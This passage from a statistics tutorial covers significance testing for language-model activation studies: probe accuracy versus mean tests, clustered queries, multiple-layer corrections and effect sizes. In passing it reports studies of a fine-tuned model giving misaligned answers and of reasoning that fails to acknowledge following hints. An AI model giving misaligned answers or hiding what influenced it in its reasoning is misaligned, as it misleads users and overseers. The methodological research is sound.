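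Matched pairs make the loss greater. In the running example, the two projections fall on opposite sides of the threshold for only about 16% of queries. For the rest, both fall on the same side, so the probe gets one right and one wrong regardless of the sentence's effect. Even when the standard error accounts for the pairing, accuracy gives a t of about 2.9, compared with 6.3 for the projected differences.

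Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) asked in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* how much worse an accuracy test is than the best possible test. They considered n samples from each of two normal distributions with the same known covariance. Half the samples are used to train a linear discriminant, and the other half to measure its accuracy. Learning a good classifier requires much more data than detecting a difference, so the training step could reduce the test's power.

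The best test and the accuracy test both need the number of samples n to grow in the same way with the number of entries p and the size of the shift. For a weak signal, the best test's expected result is nδ²/√(8p) standard deviations above chance, and the accuracy test's is nδ²/√(16πp), where δ is the length of the shift after allowing for the noise covariance. The two differ only by a constant factor of √(2π), or about 2.5. Because both grow with n, a probe that is barely better than guessing can still give a significant result if there are enough test samples.

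In *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017) deduced from the same analysis that the accuracy test needs at least 2π, or about 6.3, times as many samples as Hotelling's test. That figure holds for a half-and-half split, a known covariance, a weak signal and a number of entries that grows in proportion to the number of samples. For a model whose activations have a fixed 4,096 entries, the formulas imply that the accuracy test needs 2.5 times as many samples.

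Both figures seem too high. Ramdas and colleagues give the measured error rate a variance of 1/(2n), which would be right for n/2 test samples. But the test half contains n/2 samples from each distribution, or n in total, so the variance is 1/(4n). Correcting this reduces the factor of 2.5 to √π, or about 1.8, and the 6.3 to about 3.1. The corrected factor is the product of √2, from splitting the data, and the 1.25 calculated above, from discarding the distances from the threshold.

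These results are for large samples. Rosenblatt and colleagues simulated small datasets of 40 samples with 23 entries each, and compared accuracy tests with several versions of Hotelling's test, including some that simplify or stabilise the covariance estimate. The stabilised versions detected moderate shifts more often than any of the accuracy tests, and they kept a smaller advantage when the noise was heavy-tailed. When the shift lay in a direction with little noise, neither kind of test was clearly better. Methods that stabilised their covariance estimate did worse in that case, because stabilising it hid the signal.

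They gave several reasons for the lost power besides setting aside data for testing. Accuracy on 40 samples can take only 41 values, so the test's false-positive rate is often below the allowed 5%. Breaking ties at random helped only slightly. Probes also tend to need more stabilisation for good predictions than for a powerful test. The simulations also used shifts in the average, which Hotelling's test is designed to find, so the comparison favours it.

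The same comparison on real data also favoured the test of averages. About 200 people listened to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds in a brain scanner. With the same permutation scheme and error control, a test of averages detected a difference between the two kinds of sound in 1,232 small brain regions, and an accuracy test did so in 441. Both tests detected a difference in 399 of the regions. Nobody knows which regions truly respond differently, but the tests controlled false positives equally, so the most likely explanation is that the test of averages has greater power.

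When the activation vectors have more entries than there are samples, a probe can reach 100% accuracy on its training data even if the labels are shuffled. Training accuracy is therefore useless in this case, even though measuring it would avoid setting samples aside.

Accuracy remains the right measure of how well a particular probe will classify, which matters in medical diagnosis or for a monitor that must act on single activations. Rosenblatt and colleagues accept this, but object to using accuracy when the only goal is to establish that a difference exists.

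### Witness tests

An experimenter who has trained a probe can recover some of the lost power by comparing its average scores between the two conditions instead of testing its accuracy. Kübler and colleagues developed this idea into a general procedure, which uses half the data to learn a function h that scores each activation, then compares the two conditions' average scores on the other half. The function h is called a witness function because it shows the difference between the conditions.

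Once h is fixed, this is an ordinary comparison of two averages, and the power depends on the difference between the average scores divided by their standard deviation. So Kübler and colleagues choose h to make this ratio as large as possible on the training half. To compute the p-value, they shuffle the scores of the test half between the groups, which is fast because h does not have to be recomputed.

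The held-out direction is the simplest case. The witness for the MMD assigns an activation x its average similarity to the training activations from one condition minus its average similarity to those from the other. If similarity is the dot product, the score is

h(x) = (average of xᵢ · x) − (average of yⱼ · x) = (x̄ − ȳ) · x,

where x̄ and ȳ are the two training centroids. This is the projection of x onto the training half's centroid difference, apart from a constant scale. Choosing the linear function with the largest ratio instead gives linear discriminant analysis. Kübler and colleagues add a constant to the diagonal of its covariance matrix to stabilise it. As that constant grows, the witness turns back into the centroid difference.

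Splitting the data still reduced power in a simulation with a kernel fixed beforehand, where witness tests were less powerful than tests that used all the data for both training and testing. When the method had to choose among ten kernels, the witness test for the MMD usually did better than the standard approach, which uses the training half only to select a kernel. Kübler and colleagues recommend an even split in general.

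Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, use a neural network as the witness. They pair each sample x from one distribution with a sample y from the other and blend the two into a point on the line between them. The network receives the blend, but not which sample has more weight in it, and learns to predict the displacement y − x. If the two distributions are the same, a displacement and its reverse are equally likely for any given blend, so the best prediction is zero. On the test half, each pair's score is the dot product of the predicted and actual displacements, and a sign-flip test checks whether the mean score is above zero.

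If the network could output only a constant, its best prediction would be the average displacement in the training half, which is the centroid difference. The score would then be the projected difference, and the procedure would be the paired sign-flip test along a held-out direction. A real network can vary its output across regions, so it can also detect differences in spread or shape.

Wang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect the same kind of photographs. The two versions of their test detected the difference in more than 99% of trials. Two kernel tests that combine many kernels without splitting the data reached 94% and 86%, an automatically tuned witness test 78%, and a test based on a classifier's accuracy 40%. Comparing the classifier's average scores instead of its accuracy raised the detection rate only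 to 43%, a change well within the uncertainty. The choice of function mattered far more here than the information lost by thresholding the classifier's scores.

For images from one of four generators, the new test did worse than two kernel tests that used all the data. The kernel tests detected the difference from real photographs in 79% and 75% of trials, compared with 60% for the better zero-flow version. None of these experiments involved a language model's activations, where a shift may be much simpler in form than the difference between two sets of images.

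### Matching the test to the expected change

If the sentence shifts many entries slightly and the experimenter has no direction in mind, Chen and Qin's statistic with sign flips is a good default. If she has chosen a direction beforehand, testing along it is far better.

A shift confined to a few entries should be tested with a separate t-test on each entry, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the 4,096 tests, which raises the required t from 1.97 to about 4.5. The table shows the chance of a significant result in the running example, with 200 pairs and independent noise, when the same total shift is divided equally among different numbers of entries.

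| Entries that shift | Separate t-tests | Chen and Qin's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 12% |
| 2 | 76% | 12% |
| 4 | 37% | 12% |
| 10 | 11% | 12% |

Chen and Qin's simulations show the same pattern. With 30 samples per group and a shift of 0.93 standard deviations in 6 of 1,000 entries, the Bonferroni method detected the shift 84% of the time and their test 41%. They write that their test did better in this very sparse case, but their figures support that only for 10 samples per group. When 22 entries shifted by the same amount, their test did better with 10 or 20 samples per group, and both methods were nearly perfect with 30. Testing each entry separately also shows which entries changed, but it suits activations only if the change lines up with individual entries. The hallucination signal that Lee and colleagues studied did not line up this way.

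A simple witness is often enough to detect a change in spread. The experimenter computes each condition's centroid from queries not used in the test, measures the squared distance of every test activation from its own condition's centroid, and applies the paired test to the differences between those squared distances. Each condition needs its own centroid because distances from a shared centre would also grow if the sentence only moved the average away from it. This test detects an overall increase or decrease in variance. If variance rises in one direction and falls in another, the total may not change, and she would need to compare the covariance matrices or use a more flexible witness.

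## Dependent observations and repeated testing

The t of 6.3 in the running example can be interpreted in the usual way only if the 200 queries are independent and the experimenter ran only one test. If she produced the queries by filling in 10 templates, such as "Summarise this email about ___", queries from the same template would tend to give similar results, so the 200 queries would carry less information than 200 independent ones. If she tried many layers before choosing one, she would be likely to find a small p-value even if the added sentence had no effect.

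### How correlation weakens the evidence

Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. Suppose each of the 10 templates supplied 20 queries, and let r be the correlation between the projected differences of two queries from the same template. With m queries per template, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent queries by a factor known as the design effect:

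1 + (m − 1)r.

The 1 is a query's own variance, and each of the other m − 1 queries in its template adds a further r.

If r is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The standard error grows by √4.8, or about 2.2, and t falls from 6.3 to about 2.9. The 200 queries give about as much information as 42 independent ones. The experimenter also has only ten independent values for estimating the spread, so she should judge this t on 9 degrees of freedom, where the threshold is 2.26 instead of 1.97. The p-value rises from two in a billion to about 0.018.

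If the sentence had no effect on average and she ignored the templates, an ordinary t-test on the 200 differences would be significant in about 37% of experiments.

The relevant correlation is between projected differences, not between the projections themselves. A template about cooking may give high projections both with and without the sentence, but subtracting within matched pairs removes what they share. Differences from the same template are correlated only if the size of the sentence's effect varies between templates. When r is 0.2, the average shift per template has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If these averages are normally distributed, about one template in six shifts in the opposite direction.

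The table applies the formula to other ways of collecting queries, with r still at 0.2.

| Templates | Queries per template | Design effect | Expected t | Threshold for t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 1.97 |
| 40 | 5 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 20 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 50 | 10.8 | 1.9 | 3.18 |
| 10 | 200 | 40.8 | 3.1 | 2.26 |

The last row uses 2,000 queries, but its expected t is barely higher than that of the third row, which uses 200. With the same ten templates, the expected t never exceeds 3.2 no matter how many queries she adds, so thirty new templates would help her much more.

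### Tokens from one prompt

Each token in a prompt has its own activations, so even a few prompts can supply a large sample. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) measured the effect of counting each token as an observation. Korun gave GPT-2 small three kinds of prompt, 15 of each. Some offered almost no context ("It is"), some could continue in either of two subjects ("The bank announced record levels of"), and some combined technical terms that had almost certainly never appeared together in the model's training data. The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, which gave 900 tokens of each kind but only 15 prompts. Korun repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

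One of his measures was how closely a last-layer activation resembled the nearest of a set of reference centroids. When he used it to compare the ambiguous prompts with the novel ones, tests on single tokens were significant in 80% of the runs, while tests on the averages for each prompt were significant in 5%, the rate expected by chance. Across his comparisons, token-level tests were significant 4 to 16 times as often as prompt-level tests.

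Korun suggests that other researchers should expect inflation in this range, but the figure is hard to apply to other studies because it depends on the number of tokens per prompt and how strongly the tokens correlate. The ratio also can't exceed 20 for a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5%, since the actual rate can't exceed 100%.

He found a more stable pattern in the length of the activations, which were shortest for the novel prompts in 19 of the 20 runs. The comparison with the low-context prompts was significant in only 4 runs, and he concludes that the effect is real but that 15 prompts are too few to confirm it. The 19 runs are weaker evidence than they appear because every run used the same 45 prompts. If the 15 novel prompts produced short activations for a reason unrelated to their novelty, nearly every run would show the same pattern. It would be better to average each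 prompt over all 20 runs and run one test on the averages. That would reduce the noise from random text generation, but differences between prompts would still count as noise.

### Distances that share documents

Clusters are less obvious when each observation is a comparison between two items. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) wrote seven paraphrases of a document that defines an AI agent's identity. He also wrote seven documents of similar length and format for other agents, such as a financial analyst and a fitness coach. He averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations over all tokens in each document and measured the distances between documents at three layers.

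There are 28 distances between pairs of the eight versions of the original, and 56 between those versions and the seven other documents. The versions were closer to each other than to the other documents at every layer, and an unpaired t-test on the distances gave p-values as small as 3 × 10⁻³⁶. But these 84 distances come from only 15 documents, so they are not independent. One odd paraphrase would alter 7 of the 28 distances between versions and 7 of the 56 distances to other documents.

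A valid test could shuffle the document labels and recompute all the distances. There are 6,435 ways to choose 8 documents out of 15, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6,435, or about 0.00016. Vasilenko also reports permutation p-values below 0.0001, because none of 10,000 shuffles gave a larger difference than the original. If he shuffled the document labels, p-values that small are impossible. If he shuffled the individual distances, his permutation test has the same flaw as the t-test.

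The difference is hardly in doubt, because at two of the three layers every distance among the eight versions was smaller than every distance to another document. But the result applies only to one identity document and its paraphrases, which are not a sample of identity documents in general.

### Keeping clusters together

The simplest remedy is to average the projected differences within each template and run the t-test on the ten averages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does the same with prompts. Its main test material has 195 rows, but several rows can share a prompt, so the study averages the rows for each prompt and uses the 75 averages. If it had treated every row as a separate observation, its t could have been as high as 7.0 instead of 4.3.

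Design effects can be large. In the same study, a model fine-tuned on bad data gave misaligned answers in 27.7% of 2,100 attempts, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the 2,100 answers had been independent, the interval would have run from 25.8% to 29.6%. The reported interval is about three and a half times as wide, which corresponds to a design effect of about 12. The answers came from only 83 prompts, and more than half came from just eight of these prompts.

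A sign-flip test should flip the signs of all the differences from a template together. Ten templates allow 1,024 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With five templates it is 0.0625, so the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, no matter how many queries each template has.

The cluster bootstrap gives an interval for the average instead of a p-value. The experimenter draws ten templates at random with replacement, keeps all the queries of each template she draws, and computes the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* to study whether a model's written reasoning contains an acknowledgment that the model followed a hint about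 the user's preferences. They had 100 scenarios, each in 50 versions, and ran every version with three seeds. They resampled scenarios because resampling single transcripts would have overstated the precision. When comparing two conditions, they drew the same scenarios for both, which preserves the benefit of matching.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. The method needs enough clusters. With ten templates, a nominal 95% interval contains the true average only about 90% of the time, because the method does not correct for the small number of degrees of freedom. With 100 scenarios, the shortfall is negligible.

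A formula can replace the resampling. Miller, whose *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought such methods to the evaluation of language models, starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for the clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates it:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × (sum of (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) over all i ≠ j in the same cluster).

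If queries in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the example with 10 templates, each of the 200 queries shares a template with 19 others, which makes 3,800 products with an average of 0.2σ², where σ² is the variance. Their sum divided by 200² is 0.019σ². Adding the ordinary squared standard error of 0.005σ² gives 0.024σ², which is 4.8 times the ordinary value and matches the design effect.

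A mixed model describes the clusters explicitly. It treats the projected difference for query i in template c as

Dᵢc = μ + u_c + eᵢc,

where μ is the average shift, u_c is how far the template's own shift departs from it, and eᵢc is what remains for the single query. In the example, u has a standard deviation of 0.2 and e of 0.4. When every template has the same number of queries, testing whether μ is zero gives the same answer as the t-test on template averages. The mixed model is more useful when the templates differ in size, or when the queries belong to two kinds of cluster at once, such as templates and topics. In return, the experimenter has to assume a distribution for u, and ten templates are too few to check it.

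Researchers often skip all of these corrections. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60% too small. Correcting errors of that size would reduce a reported t of 4 to between 1.6 and 2.4.

Clusters also matter when the experimenter estimates a direction. Suppose the sentence has no average effect but shifts each template's activations in a different direction. If she puts half of each template's queries in the estimation set and half in the test set, the same ten shifts affect both sets. With 4,096 entries, isotropic noise and an r of 0.2, the test would give a t of about 45, even if she used template averages as her observations. She therefore has to assign each template entirely to one set.

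Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) took this precaution in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*. They asked models to list animals and trained classifiers to predict from the activations when a model would switch from one category, such as farm animals, to another. No category appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifiers could not succeed just by recognising animals from the training data.

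### Other prompts and other models

A test supports conclusions only about the kinds of variation in the sample, and the experimenter has sampled 200 queries but only one announcement.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised research on language for overlooking a similar limit. Experimenters would test many people on a short list of words and check whether the result would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold for other words. His remedy was to test both. With two conditions, F is the square of t, and a cautious combined value is

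F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂),

where F₁ comes from averages for each person and F₂ from averages for each word. The experimenter could record all her queries with ten different announcements. Suppose she got a t of 6.3 across queries and 3.0 across announcements. The two F values would be about 40 and 9, and the combined F about 7.3, equivalent to a t of 2.7. This is lower than either original value, because both the queries and the announcements contribute uncertainty.

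Leckie and colleagues used one fixed prompt with different random seeds to generate 100 lists of animals from each model, and treated each list as one observation. This is the right unit for estimating what would happen in further lists from that prompt. But generating more lists with new seeds could not show whether the pattern also holds for lists of cities or for a differently worded request.

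All the measurements in the persona-subspace study come from a single 14-billion-parameter model, so the t of 4.3 describes how that model responds across prompts and doesn't extend to other models. Testing a claim about language models in general requires measuring several models and treating each one as a single observation.

The study by Gema and colleagues comes closer to this. In all 15 models they tested, acknowledgments of following the hint appeared in the reasoning more often when the hint was in the user's message than when it came from a tool the model had called. Models from one developer share data and training methods, so counting them as 15 independent observations would overstate the evidence. But they belong to eight families, and counting each family once still gives a p-value of 0.008 in a two-sided sign test. The families are not fully independent either, because their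 training data overlap, but agreement across all of them is far better evidence than more queries to one model.

### Many layers, many tests

An experimenter who doesn't know where in the model to look might test each of 32 layers at 4 token positions, for a total of 128 tests. If the sentence has no effect anywhere, an average of about 6 tests will be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be over 99%.

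For 128 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/128, or about 0.0004. With 200 independent queries, reaching it requires a t of 3.6, and the shift in the running example would almost always produce a larger one. With 10 templates, it requires a t of about 5.5 on 9 degrees of freedom, but the expected t is only 2.9. A template-level sign-flip test couldn't reach the threshold with fewer than 13 templates, because its smallest possible p-value with 10 is 0.002.

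Sture Holm's 1979 method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and is never less powerful. The experimenter sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/M, the next with 0.05/(M − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The thresholds can rise because each result already declared significant leaves fewer tests that could produce a false positive.

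Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient method in 1995. It finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/M, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. The table compares the three methods on four invented p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
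| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni accepts one result, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg three.

Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, no matter how the tests depend on each other. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If 40 of the 128 tests were significant, about two might be false positives. That is acceptable for a map of the layers where the sentence has an effect, but not for a claim that depends on one layer.

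The lenient method does little to prevent a borderline false positive when many other results are strong. If 100 of the 128 tests have tiny p-values, the next one passes with any p-value below 0.039. The method's guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. A stricter version works under any dependence, but for 128 tests it divides every threshold by about 5.4.

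Korun's study shows that correcting for repeated tests can leave fewer significant results when there are few observations. He also compared the vectors that GPT-2 stores for each token before the first layer. The novel prompts led to tokens with longer vectors than the ambiguous prompts did. This difference was significant in 18 of the 20 runs before Holm's correction and in 14 after it.

### One set of flips for every layer

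The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated. Tests on neighbouring layers usually are, because each layer adds to the same residual stream. If all 128 tests gave nearly the same result, they would in effect be a single test and need almost no correction.

The maximum-statistic sign-flip test adjusts for this automatically. The experimenter starts with a held-out direction for every combination of layer and position.

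1. She computes t for all 128 combinations.
2. She picks a random sign for each query and applies it to that query's projected differences at every layer and position.
3. She recomputes the 128 values of t and records only the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. For each combination, the p-value is the proportion of recorded maxima at least as large as the original t, again ignoring its sign, with the usual addition of one to both counts.

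The test flips the sign of a query's differences at every layer or at none, so differences at neighbouring layers stay as closely correlated in the flipped data as in the original. Drawing new signs for each layer would destroy this correlation and lose the advantage over Bonferroni. The researcher should use t instead of the average difference, because activations are larger in some layers than in others and the noisiest layers would otherwise supply nearly all the maxima.

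If each pair of the 128 t values had a correlation of 0.9, the threshold for the largest would be about 2.7 instead of Bonferroni's 3.6. The test keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%, provided each query's set of 128 differences is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed.

If the queries come from templates, she flips all the queries from a template together, at every layer. The resulting p-values already account for the 128 tests, so she compares them with 0.05. Ten templates can therefore give a significant result, although they are too few to meet the Bonferroni threshold.

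### Two studies with different standards

Two studies from 2026 show how the choice of correction affects the claims one can make. Leckie and colleagues measured how strongly activations favoured the next animal just before the model named it. They expected a weaker signal when the model was about to switch category. They tested about every second layer in four models and applied Benjamini–Hochberg across each model's layers. Of 60 tests, 55 were significant, 53 of them in the expected direction. The two exceptions were in early layers. Since Benjamini–Hochberg limits the share of false positives, most of these layers must show a real difference, at least for this prompt.

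Their steering test, which added a direction to the activations to make switches more likely, was less careful. It pooled the decisions to switch or stay from every list and treated decisions within a list as independent, which makes the p-values too small. For Gemma 2 9B, the share of switches rose from 29% to 70% at one layer, a change that is probably too large for clustering to explain. The smaller effects at other layers are less certain.

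Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, asked whether hints about a user's race, gender or age change the films a model recommends. They tested nine groups in five models, with 50 matched dialogues for each combination. They counted a combination as shifted if the uncorrected p-value was below 0.05 for either how far the plot descriptions moved or the change in the share of films stereotypically linked to the group. Of the 45 combinations, 31 met this standard.

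If the hints had no effect, we would expect two to four of the 45 to pass by chance, because each has two opportunities to pass. Most of the 31 that passed must therefore be real, but we can't tell from the count which ones. Hints that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The result for adults is much less convincing, because hints that the user was an adult shifted the recommendations of only two models. If the tests were independent, a group with no effect in any model would pass in two or more of the five about 8% of the time.

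Yan and colleagues were stricter when they tested 405 contrasts for whether the effect of one hint depended on another, such as whether a hint about race had more influence alongside a hint about gender. Without a correction, about 20 would be significant by chance. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction separately to each of the 45 combinations of model, pair of attributes and measure, and 12 contrasts remained significant. If no such dependence existed, about two of the 45 sets would still contain a false positive. Eleven of the 12 contrasts came from two models, which supports the paper's conclusion that these effects are specific to particular models.

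### Tests that nobody counts

A correction works only if it includes every test that could have led to a claim. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for comparing language models, recommends correcting across all comparisons, not just those a user would be tempted to report. This is harder when the tests come from different choices within one analysis. An experimenter can use the last token or average over all tokens, take the centroid difference or a classifier's direction, and exclude outliers or keep them. Three ways of pooling, two directions and two exclusion rules make 12 analyses. If these were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level by chance 46% of the time. They usually overlap a good deal, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%.

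The choice of tokens can determine whether a study finds a difference. In Vasilenko's study, averaging over all the tokens clearly separated the versions of the identity document from the other documents. Using only the last token gave no significant difference at any layer. At layer 8, for example, the average distance was 0.234 among the versions and 0.238 to the other documents. Shortening the documents to 512 or 256 tokens did not change this. Vasilenko reports both analyses and suggests that the last token mainly carries information about what comes next. Reporting only one analysis would have misled readers about how general the result is.

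Checking the result while still collecting data is another form of repeated testing. Users of Dawson's averaging machine could stop once the signal was clear, which is sensible when recording a response that is known to exist, but not when testing whether one exists. If there is no real difference, an experimenter who runs the test after 50, 100, 150 and 200 queries, and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, gets a false positive about 13% of the time.

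One remedy is to write down the analysis plan before seeing the data and not change it afterwards. The plan should name the layer, the position, how to pool tokens, the source of the direction, the unit of analysis, the number of queries, the rule for excluding any of them, the test and the correction. The researcher can run other analyses later but should report them as exploratory.

Vasilenko posted his experimental plan to an online repository before collecting data and applied a Bonferroni correction for the three layers. Neither step corrected the mistake of treating distances that share documents as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a check that can expose such errors: it also compares two samples from the same model. If an analysis finds significant differences between such samples more than 5% of the time, the analysis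 is flawed.

The other remedy is to set aside a final set of queries that she leaves untouched while exploring. She can try all 128 combinations of layer and position on the first set, choose one, and test only that one on the final set, with no correction. Suppose a shift has an expected t of 4 with 200 queries. Testing all 128 combinations on all 200 queries with a Bonferroni correction would detect it about 65% of the time. If she explored with 100 queries and chose the right combination, the other 100 would confirm the shift about 80% of the time. She might choose the wrong one, so splitting the queries is not always better. But it accounts for every choice she made while exploring, including those she forgot to count, and it avoids the exaggerated estimate that comes from picking the largest of many results.

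If her queries come from templates, the final set needs new templates. If the test fails and she chooses another layer, the final set has become part of the exploration, so she needs fresh queries to confirm the new choice.

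## How large the difference is and what it could be used for

The running example gives a t of 6.3 with 200 pairs and would give a t of 20 with 2,000, even though the added sentence would move the activations by the same amount. A p-value depends on both the size of the shift and the number of pairs, so it doesn't measure the size alone. The table shows three very different shifts that all give a t of about 6.3 when the correlation within pairs is 0.9.

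| Shift, d | Pairs | Best accuracy for one activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 54% |
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 50.4% |

*Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* describes the common misconception that a significant result means a large effect and a non-significant one means a small effect or none. It repeats the usual advice to report an effect size and its confidence interval alongside the p-value.

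### Five measures of one shift

The experimenter can choose from several effect sizes, and for the same data they give quite different impressions.

| Measure | Running example | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.20 | the average shift with the spread of single projections |
| d_z | 0.45 | the average shift with the spread of projected differences |
| Overlap | 92% | the two distributions of projections |
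| AUC | 0.556 | random projections from different queries |
| Pairs shifting as expected | 67% | the two projections of the same query |

The overlap is the area that lies under both bell curves, 2Φ(−d/2). Half the overlap is the lowest possible error rate for classifying one projection, so with an overlap of 92%, the best possible accuracy is 54%.

The last two rows both give the probability that a projection with the sentence is higher than one without it. The AUC is for projections from different queries, so it includes the variation between queries. The 67% is for projections from the same query. Lakens makes the same distinction with invented film ratings, where d is 1.13 and d_z is 1.50. If different people rated the two films, a random rating of the first would be higher than a random rating of the second 79% of the time. If each person rated both films, the first would get the higher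 rating 93% of the time.

### Why d_z does not measure separability

If the experimenter mistook her d_z of 0.45 for d, she would expect to classify 59% of single activations correctly, but the true limit along this direction is 54%. The error grows with the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, d_z is 1.41 and she would expect 76% accuracy, but the two distributions still overlap by 92%.

A high d_z helps with classification when someone has both activations for a query but doesn't know which condition each came from. Guessing that the higher projection came from the condition with the sentence would be right 67% of the time. A monitor that sees each query only once can't make this comparison.

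Lakens generally recommends reporting a version of d that uses the average standard deviation of the two conditions. Readers need d_z to plan a new paired experiment, and they can calculate it from t and the number of pairs. To calculate d, they also need the correlation between paired projections or the standard deviation of single projections.

Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens describes these values as arbitrary and recommends them only for findings too new to compare with anything else. An intervention that reliably reduced suicide rates would matter greatly even with a d of 0.1. But even with a d of 0.8, a classifier can be right only 66% of the time, which is far too unreliable for most decisions about single activations.

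Another problem with the labels is that d depends on which queries the experimenter chose. If she used only requests about cooking, their projections might vary half as much, and the same shift would have a d of 0.4. An alternative is to compare an effect with others from the same field. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (Glaser, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to calculate the distribution needed for this. For activations, this comparison would make sense only between studies with similar queries, layers and directions.

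### Shifts in raw units

The experimenter can also express the shift as a percentage of an activation's length. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 4,096 entries, a typical activation is about 64 units from its centroid, and its length is usually at least 64. A shift of 0.2 is then at most about 0.3% of that length.

This percentage makes almost any shift look negligible, because an activation's length includes variation in thousands of irrelevant directions. The direction that Lee and colleagues used to detect hallucinations was fairly informative even though it accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. The percentage is more useful for comparing layers, since activations are longer in some layers than in others.

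A second raw measure compares the shift with the distance between two reference conditions. The experimenter could record activations for her queries once with no mention of a test and once with a long, unmistakable description of one. If the long description raises the average projection by 2 standard deviations and her one-sentence announcement raises it by 0.2, the announcement produces 10% of the reference shift. This percentage is easier to interpret than d and doesn't depend on how much the queries vary, but it does depend on the chosen reference and ignores movement in other directions.

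### The uncertainty of an effect size

For n pairs, the standard error of d_z is approximately

√(1/n + d_z² / (2n)).

The first term comes from uncertainty about the mean of the projected differences, and the second from uncertainty about their standard deviation. In the running example, the standard error is 0.074, so the 95% confidence interval for d_z runs from about 0.30 to 0.59. If the sentence's effects on queries are normally distributed, this interval corresponds to between 62% and 72% of queries moving in the expected direction.

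The corresponding interval for d is about 0.14 to 0.26, which gives a best accuracy between 53% and 55%. With a t of 6.3, the experimenter can therefore be confident that this direction is nearly useless for classifying single activations.

Smaller samples leave much more doubt. For the ten pairs of film ratings, d_z is 1.50 and its interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.4. (Lakens gives 0.42 to 1.80, but that interval is centred on 1.11, so it seems to belong to the ordinary d of 1.13.)

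### Why the largest of many effects is overestimated

A confidence interval assumes that the experimenter would have reported the effect whatever its size. If she reported it because it was large, its measured size probably reflects luck as well as a real shift.

If a researcher tests 128 combinations of layer and position with 200 pairs, and the true d is 0.063 in every one, each test has an expected t of 2. If the tests are independent, the largest t averages about 4.6, which corresponds to a d of 0.145, more than twice the true value. Even with no effect anywhere, the largest result in either direction would correspond to a d of about 0.09. Correlation between layers reduces this exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

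Reporting only significant results also inflates the estimated difference. With a true d of 0.05 and 200 pairs, about a third of experiments would find a significant increase, and their estimates would average 0.084.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used effect size to select components in five models that answer questions about images and sometimes report objects that are not there. To measure how much each component contributed, they corrupted the image, restored that component's original output, and recorded how far the correct answer recovered. They kept a component if this recovery differed significantly between correct and hallucinated answers and d was above 0.3 or below −0.3.

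Each comparison used 1,000 samples, of which roughly 130 to 160 were hallucinations, so the standard error of d was about 0.09. A component with a true d of 0.25 would pass the 0.3 cut-off about 30% of the time, and when it did, its measured d would average 0.36. Many components were close to the cut-off, and raising it to 0.35 reduced the number selected in one model from 45 to 28.

Liu and colleagues based their main practical claim on a direct test rather than on these estimates. They weakened the selected components that seemed to promote hallucinations, and hallucinations fell by 40% to 76% on samples they had not used for selecting components or for tuning.

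### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A non-significant t-test can't establish that a sentence makes no meaningful difference, because there may have been too few queries to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend an equivalence test instead.

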